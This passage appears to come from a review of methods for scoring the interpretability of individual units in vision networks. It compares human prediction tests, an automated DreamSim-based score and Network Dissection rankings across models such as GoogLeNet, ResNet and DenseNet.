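Other researchers avoid labels and test whether people can predict what activates a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. The share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score, and guessing gives 0.5.

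The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine models, with 30 participants per unit. With natural images as examples, all nine models scored about 0.8, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. No model did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest in the study. Scores did not generally improve with larger models or larger training sets.

These scores describe only the extremes of a unit's activations. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with query images from less extreme levels. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, the first level below the extremes, and units that had been easy were not necessarily easy at the new levels. Like a tight activation threshold, the easy version of the task reveals little about how a unit responds at less extreme activations.

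Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating query images, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of examples, and $s$ the average similarity between a query and a set. The probability of a correct choice is

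$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries. The paper gives α as 0.16, but the score could then never exceed about 0.65, and many units score above 0.9. The formula probably ought to divide by 0.16. If the four similarities were 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, in the order above, the bracket would equal 0.5 and $p$ would be 0.96.

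The machine score correlates at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the machine score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and new participants found the first group much easier than the second.

For whole models the correlation is 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. It is calculated over 14 experimental conditions from nine models, two of which appear several times, probably with the harder queries. Much of the correlation could therefore come from differences in query difficulty rather than between models.

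Doing without words avoids problems with synonyms, missing labels and how specific the labels are, but the results still depend on the images. Both studies took their examples and queries from ImageNet. If a unit responds to something rare in ImageNet, its top-ranked images would be a mixture of second-best matches, and the unit could seem uninterpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a feather unit's top ImageNet images would probably all show birds. Participants could then answer correctly by looking for birds, without realising that the unit responds to feathers.

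Images synthesised to activate a unit as strongly as possible remove the need for example photographs. But in the 2023 study, which still used photographs as query images, synthesised images helped participants less than natural images did for every model tested with both. When the queries were slightly harder, performance fell almost to chance.

Scores like these don't measure variety either. A layer of 512 identical dog units could get a nearly perfect average. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* offers separate automated measures of how clear a unit's examples are, how many distinct meanings those examples have, and how much units duplicate one another. These measures could supplement the average, although they too start from example images.

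### Whether the rankings agree

Bau and colleagues described IoU in 2017 as an objective score that is comparable across networks. If the IoU ranking of networks reflected interpretability in general, a measure without labels should produce a similar ranking, but it does not do so for the three architectures that appear in both comparisons. The table ranks them from 1 (most interpretable) to 3.

| Architecture | Unique detectors | Machine score, most extreme queries | Machine score, less extreme queries |
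|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| DenseNet | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 3 | 1 | 1 |

GoogLeNet has the fewest unique detectors of the three models but the highest machine score. Its average of 0.908 is the highest among all 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues scored. The averages range only from about 0.80 to 0.91, so small changes in method could reorder many of the models in between.

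*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that Network Dissection found more concepts in deeper and wider networks. Across the 835 models, however, more accurate classifiers tended to have lower machine scores, with a correlation of −0.54.

Part of the explanation is that the measures summarise a network differently. Network Dissection's figure is a total for one layer, which grows with the number of units, while the machine score is an average over units in nearly all layers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes that even in the ResNet only a small fraction of units exceeded an IoU of 0.04. Such a network can have the most unique detectors and still have a mediocre average score. The comparisons also used different versions of each architecture and different training data.

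Different kinds of unit also score well on the different measures. In a ResNet-50, the machine score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Colour units can hardly pass Network Dissection's default threshold, whereas a unit for a complex object can.

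The two approaches give more similar results for layers within a network. The machine score tends to be higher in wider layers and, for most of a network's depth, in later ones. Network Dissection also finds more object detectors in late layers, and more unique detectors when a layer is widened.

In CoSy, the ranking of two vision transformers also depended on the labelling method. Kopf and colleagues used the same test to score labels for ViT-B/16, which was trained with ImageNet's class labels, and DINO ViT-S/8, which was self-supervised. With labels from *CLIP-Dissect*, the average AUC was 0.78 for ViT-B/16 and 0.95 for DINO ViT-S/8. With labels from INVERT, the averages were 0.89 and 0.73, respectively.

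This is consistent with the narrower claim that Network Dissection's ranking stays the same when the pass mark changes, but it undermines the inference from "more unique detectors" to "more interpretable". A direct test would apply both measures to the same layers of the same networks, using the same images, and compare equal numbers of units. If GoogLeNet still came first on one measure and last on the other, differences in layer width and training data could no longer explain the result.
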